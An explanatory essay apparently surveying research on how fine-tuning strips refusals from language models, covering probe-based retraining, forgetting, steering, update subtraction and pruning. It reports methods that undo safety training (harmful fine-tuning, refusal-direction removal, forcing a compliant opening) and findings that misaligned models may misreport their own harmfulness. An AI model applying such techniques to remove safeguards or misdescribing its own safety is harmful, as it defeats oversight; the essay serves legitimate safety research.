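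At each of 50 training steps, the model wrote replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. A probe at layer 19 gave every token of these replies a score $z$, with scores above 0 counting as harmful. Training then adjusted the model to reduce the average loss over the set $T$ of reply tokens,

$$L=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\left(0,\,1+z(h_t)\right),$$

which is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A second term kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original ones. None of the training data showed the model how to refuse.

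When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the loss fell to zero but the replies stayed largely harmful. The model had moved the hidden states for harmful and harmless replies in the same direction, across the probe's boundary. For example, if harmful tokens score 2 and harmless ones −2, their losses are 3 and 0. Subtracting 3 from both scores gives −1 and −5, which makes both losses zero but leaves the harmful tokens 4 points higher. A new probe trained on Llama after this process had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 before it.

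The fixed probe's score no longer tracked the harmful behaviour. At least in these replies, a hidden state's position along the probe's direction didn't determine whether the model wrote harmful text. Lee and colleagues had seen probe scores shift similarly after harmful fine-tuning, although that training didn't target their probe.

The researchers got much better results when, after every step, they ran the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless labelled replies through the current model and refitted the probe to separate them. Shifting all hidden states in the same way then doesn't reduce the loss, because the boundary moves too. To reduce it, the model has to write replies that look less like the harmful examples. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90° during training.

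The next table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests, where 0 means no harmful help and higher scores mean more. The original Llama-3-8B, with its refusals intact, scores 0.09. The researchers also tried a group of 16 non-linear probes, which flags a token if any probe in the group does.

| Probe used in training | Llama-3-8B without refusal direction | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.73 |
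| One, fixed | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| One, adjusted each step | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| One, retrained from scratch each step | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Sixteen, fixed | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Sixteen, adjusted each step | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sixteen, retrained from scratch each step | 0.22 | 0.05 |

For comparison, preference training on 750 pairs of harmless and harmful replies lowered the score to 0.52 in Llama and 0.15 in Mistral. The pairs came from the same source as the probes' examples, so the hidden states seem to provide a useful training signal beyond the text, especially in Llama.

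In the versions trained with adjusted probes, at most 1% of replies were explicit refusals, so the low harmfulness scores don't mean that the models had begun to refuse again. The "natural refusals" in the ICML paper's title are mostly replies that reinterpret the request or change the subject. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Some replies looked like compliance but contained only placeholders or invented code. Many others, particularly from Mistral, were repetitive or broken text, which also gets a low harmfulness score.

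The training in this experiment penalised a harm signal in the model's reply, whereas refusal requires a harm signal in the request to make the model decline. The training procedure used the retained information, and the model learned a new way of writing as a result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the old harm signal had regained control of refusal.

Two further tests support this reading. First, the researchers ran the tool for removing refusal directions on the retrained models. The score changed by between −0.03 and +0.07 in those trained with adjusted probes, but rose from 0.09 to 0.76 in the original Llama-3-8B. The new behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the direction that normally controls refusal. Second, they forced each reply to begin with a phrase promising a step-by-step guide. The original model's score rose to 0.59, while the version trained with sixteen adjusted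 probes scored 0.07. Refusal training acts mostly on a reply's opening, whereas the probes had scored every token.

However, further fine-tuning easily undid the new behaviour. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the sixteen-probe Llama's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama-3-8B's hardly changed (0.11 to 0.12). When at least 20% of the conversations were harmful, every model's final score was between 0.66 and 0.87. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that probe training made only a small update to a model that had already lost its refusals, and that any further training overrides that update.

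The high AUC of new probes after all this training should also be interpreted with some caution. The researchers trained and tested those probes on labelled replies from a public dataset, so the probes measure how the model represents text it reads, not text it writes. A probe could also classify such replies well using vocabulary alone. In one harmless cooking reply from a retrained model, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

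### What misaligned models say about themselves

A retained signal might also show up in a model's own answers. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the damage by training the models on correct answers or secure code.

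At each stage they took three measurements, all scaled from 0 to 1. For harmfulness, the models answered 320 provocative prompts ten times each, and only the worst reply to each prompt counted. For intentions, the models chose between a harmless and a harmful action in hypothetical situations. For self-assessment, the models were asked whether they were harmless or harmful, in four formats that included a direct choice and a numerical rating. The table gives averages over the three model sizes.

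| Training | Harmfulness of replies | Harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.00 | Near 0 |
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The misaligned models described themselves as much more harmful than the originals did, but this difference mostly disappeared after realignment. Across all 15 versions, self-assessment and harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it, though they warn that a deceptive model could misreport.

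The models' self-assessments match their behaviour least well after realignment, when a developer would most want to rely on them. Realignment reduced the largest trivia model's harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18. The average of 0.43 across all three trivia models implies that the two smaller ones averaged about 0.55, down from 0.60 and 0.73. Their replies had improved only modestly, but their self-assessed harmfulness had dropped clearly. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since measured harmfulness reflects the worst of ten replies, but the changes still suggest that the smaller models described themselves as safer than they were.

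The trivia results also have a simpler explanation. Those models had learned to answer questions incorrectly. The original models describe themselves as harmless, so a habit of giving the wrong answer would produce the answer "harmful" without any self-knowledge. The models trained on insecure code were not trained to answer questions incorrectly, and their ratings of their own harmfulness rose less, although their replies were also less harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues raise the related possibility that fine-tuning teaches a model to describe itself as misaligned without any introspection.

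Reasoning models sometimes describe an adopted role without being asked. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini to give incorrect answers in a narrow domain, then read its written reasoning. The original model sometimes mentioned its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained one occasionally described itself as a different, misaligned character. The misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

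None of this shows whether a model's stated judgment agrees with its internal harm signal. Vaugrante and colleagues examined only the models' outputs, and they asked the models about themselves, whereas a harmfulness probe concerns the user's request. A model could correctly call itself harmless and still fail to recognise that a request is dangerous, or it could recognise the danger, answer anyway and describe itself as helpful. To test for agreement, researchers would have to ask a fine-tuned model about each request separately, for instance with Zhao and colleagues' question about whether the request could cause harm, and compare the answer with that request's harmfulness score. Even a mismatch would be ambiguous, because the fine-tuning might have changed how the model answers questions about harm without changing the signal itself.

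## What intact recognition implies about forgetting

A fine-tuned model that complies with requests it still recognizes as harmful may have learned a new policy without forgetting anything. The best evidence that a model can fail at a task while retaining the underlying knowledge comes from experiments on ordinary facts, where researchers can control what the model had learned beforehand.

### Facts that survive a collapse in performance

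*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) divides task performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. It calls a drop in performance spurious forgetting if the knowledge remains and only the task alignment is lost.

They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a model from scratch on descriptions of 100,000 of these people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 others. Within the first 150 of the 62,500 steps in this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

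To check whether the facts had survived, the team took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each one for a single pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining didn't include the tested answers, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. Accuracy was nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the final model, so nearly all the facts had survived.

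Changes to the lower layers account for part of the damage. When Zheng and colleagues froze these layers during the last stage, final accuracy on the old questions rose from 11% to 44%. The best alternative that used no old data reached 31% and did somewhat worse on the new task. Replaying a stored fifth of the old data raised accuracy to 77%.

The team also tested safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Qi and colleagues' ten identity-shifting examples, and the share of AdvBench requests it failed to refuse rose from 0% to 99.80%. Ten more training steps on ten refusals written by the original model lowered the share to 0.77%. Freezing the bottom six layers during the identity-shifting stage kept the share at 1.15%, but freezing only three left it at 79.61%. Freezing layers may not protect against harmful fine-tuning, which removed Llama-3.1-8B's refusals even with layers 0 to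 17 frozen.

The recovery is weaker evidence here than in the experiment on invented people. Ten refusals demonstrate the behaviour that the test measures, and a model that refused everything would also score well. One of the ten requests was for advice on evicting a tenant legally. The original model had treated it as a request for help with an illegal eviction and refused, so the examples didn't consistently separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

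Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how new facts can hide old ones. They trained a model on invented people, then on new people whose answers came from a part of the vocabulary that one group of old facts never used. Recall of that group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined. To separate the causes, they split the change in each old fact's logits since the start of fine-tuning into two parts,

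$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t),$$

where $c(t)$ is the average change over old facts about the same attribute and $v_a(t)$ is specific to fact $a$. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline.

The shared part resembles a rise in $b$ in the three-number formula, since it pushes every answer towards the new ones without damaging what distinguishes the old facts. Harmful fine-tuning could plausibly produce such a shift, because its training answers also share compliant openings, which became more likely in Llama 2. But Palit and colleagues studied recall of facts, and refusal may behave differently.

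Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, uses two thresholds to distinguish true from spurious forgetting. Forgetting counts as true if the hidden states for the old task have moved by more than 0.3. It counts as spurious if they have moved less than that, but a score for how well the first token of the answer fits the old task has dropped below 0.7. Wang reports identification accuracy of 86.2% to 90.6% for Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

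Wang attributes this to training that usually aligns only the first few tokens of an answer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.85 at the first token to 0.42 at the tenth. These measurements come from tasks such as sorting newsgroup posts by topic, so they don't establish that the rule works for refusal. Tian and colleagues found large rotations of the harmfulness direction in models where retrained probes still worked, and a rule based on distance might misclassify that as true forgetting. A model could also lose the link from harm to refusal with little movement in its hidden states, and the rule would then misclassify the loss as spurious.

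### From recognition to a new policy

The argument that a fine-tuned model has learned a new policy and forgotten nothing can be set out in four steps:

1. After fine-tuning, the model still recognises harmful requests.
2. If it had forgotten its safety training, it would not recognise them.
3. So it has not forgotten its safety training.
4. Since it now complies, it must have learned a new policy of complying.

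The second step is false because a model can lose the link from harm to refusal and still detect harm, just as someone can forget what to do when a fire alarm sounds and still recognise the alarm. The evidence from OLMo-3 and other base models strengthens this objection. If models can mostly tell harmful requests from harmless ones before safety training, then safety training mainly adds the link, and intact recognition is almost no evidence of whether the link survived.

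The fourth step doesn't follow either. In the toy model, cutting the link makes the model comply even if $b$ doesn't increase. Chat models answer most requests by default, so a model that has lost the exception for harmful ones will answer those too.

Intact recognition therefore rules out only the first of the three explanations, lost recognition. Zheng and colleagues' distinction doesn't rule out the other two, because in their cases the model does lose its task alignment. For refusal, an obvious candidate for task alignment is the link from recognizing harm to declining.

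### Testing with a stronger harm signal

A lost link and an override predict different responses to steering. In the toy model, a strong enough harm signal restores refusal under an override but never after a lost link. Refusal starts when $h$ exceeds

$$h^*=\frac{b}{w}.$$

This threshold is 1 in the original model and 5 under the override, and it doesn't exist when $w=0$. A weakened link makes the test harder to read, as raising $h$ from 3 to 7 shows:

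| | $w$ | $b$ | Result at $h=3$ | Result at $h=7$ | Threshold $h^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link lost | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | None |
| Link weakened | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Override | 1 | 5 | −2 | 2 | 5 |

A model with a weakened link and a model with an override start refusing at the same point, but each extra unit of $h$ adds 0.2 with the weakened link and 1 with the override. Counting refusals would not reveal this difference. Researchers would have to measure how quickly the model's preference for refusal words grows as they add more of the harmfulness direction, and compare that slope with the original model's.

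Other problems besides an overlong steering vector could make the test misleading. If fine-tuning has rotated the harmfulness direction, steering along the old one may fail even though the link is intact. If the harmfulness direction also contains a refusal component, steering along it could restore refusals without using the link. Steering along character directions still works in models corrupted by bad examples, but this is evidence about the harmfulness direction only by analogy.

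Lee and colleagues tested the refusal end of the link by writing the original model's refusal direction back into the affected layers of Llama-3.1-8B after harmful fine-tuning. In the toy model, the refusal signal is the product $w\cdot h$. If the link was lost, restoring the signal to its original value of 3 should bring refusals back, since $3-1=2$. Under an override, it should have no effect, because the signal was already 3 and $3-5=-2$.

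The intervention recovered little, which on its own favours an override. But the upper layers of this model allow refusals when they receive the original model's entire hidden state, which an override there should have prevented. A better explanation is that refusal in this model depends on more than one direction. When Lee and colleagues reduced the full copy to a single direction, it recovered little in Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, but in OLMo-2-13B it could do as well as the full copy. The toy model's single refusal signal may therefore describe some models much better than others.

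### Relearning refusal from a few examples

Quick recovery is weaker evidence for an override than it may seem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reason roughly that a few examples could hardly rebuild a lost link. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra refusal training, until neither model gave a harmful answer to any test request. Benign fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate of harmful answers to between 59.6% and 85.7%, depending on the model and the amount of refusal training. Ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. After benign fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 50 safety examples were enough. They conclude that the safety-relevant representations remain intact and only their connection to the output is disrupted.

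The toy model doesn't support using recovery speed in this way to distinguish a lost link from an override. Suppose that training on refusals adjusts both $w$ and $b$ by gradient descent with the same learning rate. The quantity $w\cdot h-b$ changes by $h$ for each unit of $w$ and by −1 for each unit of $b$. After a total amount of training $G$, $w$ has therefore grown by $hG$ and $b$ has shrunk by $G$, so

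$$w\cdot h-b\;\text{ has risen by }\;(h^2+1)\,G.$$

With $h=3$, the rise is $10G$. The lost link starts at −1 and the override at −2, so the lost link actually recovers first:

| Explanation | Value before retraining | $G$ needed to restore refusal | Harmless requests at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link lost | −1 | More than 0.1 | Still answered |
| Override | −2 | More than 0.2 | Still answered |
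| Recognition lost | −2 | More than 1 | Refused as well |

If recognition is lost, harmful and harmless requests both have $h=-1$. Training the model to refuse again then takes several times as long, and when it succeeds the model refuses everything. Fast, selective recovery is therefore evidence that the model still recognises harm. It doesn't show what had happened to the link between recognition and refusal, because a strong harm signal makes even a missing link quick to rebuild.

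The order between the first two rows depends on the chosen numbers, and real networks have far more than two weights to adjust. The calculation does show that a few examples can be enough in either case, and why recovery experiments need to include harmless requests. *Safety Offset Learning* trained a model on refusals alone, and the model refused harmless requests too.

Guo and colleagues' results after 5,000 examples give another reason for caution. In the Llama model with the most refusal training, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.1% to 27.6%, where guessing gives 25%. Retraining on safety examples restored refusals but raised the MMLU score by only about half a point. Refusal can evidently come back in a model whose other abilities are in poor shape, so its return doesn't imply that the rest of the model is intact. (The MMLU drop could itself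 be partly spurious forgetting.)

What these experiments lack is a comparison with learning from scratch. Since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work in 1885, psychologists have measured retention by savings, the reduction in effort when someone learns the same material again:

$$\text{savings}=\frac{n_{\text{first}}-n_{\text{again}}}{n_{\text{first}}}.$$

If a comparable model without safety training needed 200 examples to learn selective refusal and the fine-tuned model needed ten, the savings would be 95%. If the comparison model also needed only ten, the savings would be zero, and the fast recovery would not be evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept anything from its safety training. A base model would be a reasonable comparison, although it would also have to learn the chat format.

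Guo and colleagues also brought refusals back without training, by starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This lowered the rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in Llama models with extensive refusal training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in those with less. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no safety knowledge, so the models must already have it. But a refusal opening works similarly on the Llama 2 base model, which never had safety training, so much of the effect may come from a general tendency to continue text as it began.

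### Subtracting what fine-tuning added

If fine-tuning only added a push to comply, subtracting that push should bring refusals back. To test this, researchers need to isolate the part of the weight update responsible for compliance, because subtracting the whole update just returns the original model and proves nothing.

One way is to break each weight matrix's update into components ordered by size,

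$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots,$$

and remove the largest. Lee and colleagues removed the top two from four models after short harmful fine-tuning that changed only the attention weights. Refusal rates returned to between 0.76 and 1.00, whereas removing two random directions never raised them above 0.26. The random directions carried less of the update, though, so this doesn't show that the top two were special in any way other than size. In a somewhat longer run on Llama-3.1-8B, the top two components made up about 60% of the update, measured by squared size.

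The repair also worked less well after more thorough training. In Llama-3.1-8B, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate after the short runs, but 74% when fine-tuning also changed the MLP weights and 35% after eight passes over the data instead of three. A simple shift toward compliance, shared by all harmful requests, could account for most of the effect of a short fine-tuning run and less of it later, as the changes spread. Palit and colleagues found something similar with facts in OLMo 2 1B. Removing the top component of every update restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, but did not reverse the slower erosion of individual facts. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference.

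Subtraction does not always work. Zheng and colleagues subtracted a scaled-down version of the change produced by the earlier part of training on new people. When they kept accuracy on the new questions above 99%, accuracy on the old ones reached only 22.6%.

After benign fine-tuning, the damage may lie in a different part of the update. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a repair that removes what looks like random noise and keeps the structured part that carries the new task. This is nearly the opposite of removing the largest components. Refusal recovered even though the researchers set the cutoff without any safety data. If both results hold up, harmful fine-tuning weakens refusal through what it teaches most strongly, while benign fine-tuning can weaken it as a side effect of teaching something else. In the benign case, the model would not have learned a policy of complying with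 harmful requests.

Even if subtracting the update restores refusal, that doesn't show whether fine-tuning added an override or cut a link. If fine-tuning lowered $w$ by 1, subtracting the update raises $w$ by 1, and refusal returns just as it would if the update had raised $b$. Learning the update in a separate run is less circular. *LSSF* (2026) fine-tunes a safe model on harmful examples, extracts the main components of the change, and reverses them to repair a different fine-tuned model. But the separate run also starts from a model that refuses, so its update may cut the link as well as add an override.

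A cleaner version would learn the compliance update in a model that never refused requests in the first place. Such an update could raise $b$ but could not cut a link. Suppose it raises $b$ by 4. Subtracting it from the override model gives $b=1$ again, and the model refuses only harmful requests. Subtracting it from the model with the lost link gives $b=-3$ and a value of $0+3=3$ for every request, so that model would refuse even a request for a cake recipe. In practice, though, an update learned in one model may not have the same effect in another.

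### Whether compliance is newly learned

The idea of a new policy has a further problem, because a model that starts giving harmful answers may be using abilities it already had. Orgad and colleagues provide evidence for this with pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. To find weights that support harmful answers, they used answers from a version of each model whose refusals they had disabled. They scored each weight $W$ by

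$$I=W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where $L$ is lower when the model is more likely to produce the harmful answer. Setting $W$ to zero changes $L$ by about $-I$. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it raises $L$ by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. The team pruned the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

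They then fine-tuned the pruned and unpruned models on Dolly and used StrongREJECT to measure the harmfulness of their answers to harmful requests:

| Model | Unpruned, then fine-tuned | Pruned, then fine-tuned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 31.8% |

The team had chosen the weights before this fine-tuning, so much of the harmful compliance that normally follows it must depend on mechanisms the model already had. The effect is much smaller in the largest model, where the difference isn't much larger than the variation between runs.

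Another possible explanation is that the pruned models gave fewer harmful answers because they started with stronger refusals, not because they lacked the means to comply. They had become more cautious and refused too many harmless requests, which suggests that some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal. Orgad and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation for models without the extra fine-tuning. When they disabled refusal in a pruned model, it often produced incoherent text instead of usable answers to harmful requests. They did not report the same check for the models fine-tuned on Dolly.

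Pruning shows that the models needed these weights to give harmful answers, but it doesn't show that the weights are sufficient. Harmful fine-tuning largely restored the pruned models' ability to give such answers, though some of the new answers looked like harmful advice but had no usable content. So fine-tuning can rebuild the mechanism when it is missing, even if it normally relies on the existing one.

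These results concern the model's ability to produce harmful answers, not the policy that determines when it uses that ability. Fine-tuning could teach a new policy that uses existing mechanisms. It could also extend the model's habit of answering harmless requests to harmful ones, which would be more like removing the exception for harmful requests than learning a new policy.

### The best case for each explanation

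*RefusalGuard* (2026) provides the strongest direct evidence for a lost link between recognition and refusal. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples and tracked a set of directions that mediate refusal in the original model. As training went on, harmful requests activated these directions less, and the directions moved. If recognition stayed intact, as fixed probes on the same model suggest, the weaker refusal signal means the link had weakened.

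The objection is that the activation measurements use the original model's directions, so a refusal signal that had moved to a different direction would look like one that had faded. The signal may also fade because the model is now preparing to comply, regardless of what made it comply.

The best evidence for an override comes from Guo and colleagues, who examined Llama-3.1-8B after benign fine-tuning on 100 examples. Using the logit lens, they found that the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and ended up higher. The model was apparently still building up a refusal when a stronger push to comply overrode it, as we would expect with $w=1$ and $b=5$. This also fits Zhao and colleagues' report that harmful fine-tuning barely changed the refusal score at the end of the prompt.

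Guo and colleagues also ran a causal test. They copied the original model's hidden state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the position that produces the first word. Copying it at the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. But the model converts that hidden state directly into the scores for the first word, so copying it must restore nearly all of the preference, whatever caused the change. The smaller effects at earlier layers are more interesting because they suggest that the fine-tuned layers above can undo a refusal that is forming, although the copied position could still draw on information from other, unrestored positions.

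Both accounts could be correct for the same model. *RefusalGuard* concerns harmful fine-tuning, which trains directly against refusal, whereas Guo and colleagues studied benign fine-tuning. Running both sets of measurements on models from each kind of training would show whether the outcome, a weaker link or a stronger push to comply, depends on the kind of data.

The argument that models lose recognition is strongest for long or extensive training. Palit and colleagues found that information about individual facts erodes slowly but does eventually disappear, and Guo and colleagues attribute the wider damage after 5,000 examples to catastrophic forgetting. Neither group measured recognition of harm, but together their results make it risky to assume that what survives training on 100 examples will survive training on many thousands.

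### What counts as forgetting

Some of the disagreement is about what "forgetting" means. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses the term for the loss of safe behaviour during fine-tuning, which its researchers try to prevent by adding a small number of well-chosen safety examples. In this sense, a model that no longer refuses has forgotten to refuse, even if it still recognises harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues count only lost knowledge as true forgetting. *RefusalGuard* argues that generic forgetting alone does not adequately explain the loss of refusal, because fine-tuning displaces the specific structures behind it. A reader who considers those structures part of what the model had learned could also call this forgetting.

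Palit and colleagues point to an older distinction in psychology between information that is stored and information that is accessible. Someone who can't recall a name until they hear its first letter has stored the name but can't access it without help. The distinction works well for facts, because a model can store a fact and still fail to output it.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that moves a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B back towards its original safety behaviour. After three steps, the model's losses on harmful examples correlated at 0.996 with the original model's. The researchers take this as support for the idea that the old safety properties remain "geometrically accessible" after fine-tuning. But further training can produce many behaviours, including ones the model never had, so being able to restore the safety behaviour doesn't show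 that the model had stored it.

Refusal is also a disposition rather than a fact, so it is less clear what storing it would mean. Under an override, refusal is still stored in the sense that the link keeps its old strength and the model would refuse if the push to comply were weaker. When $w=0$, nothing in the toy model corresponds to a stored refusal. The harm signal remains, but it was there before the model learned to refuse, and the link that safety training added is gone. It would be misleading to call this case spurious forgetting just because ten examples can restore the link.
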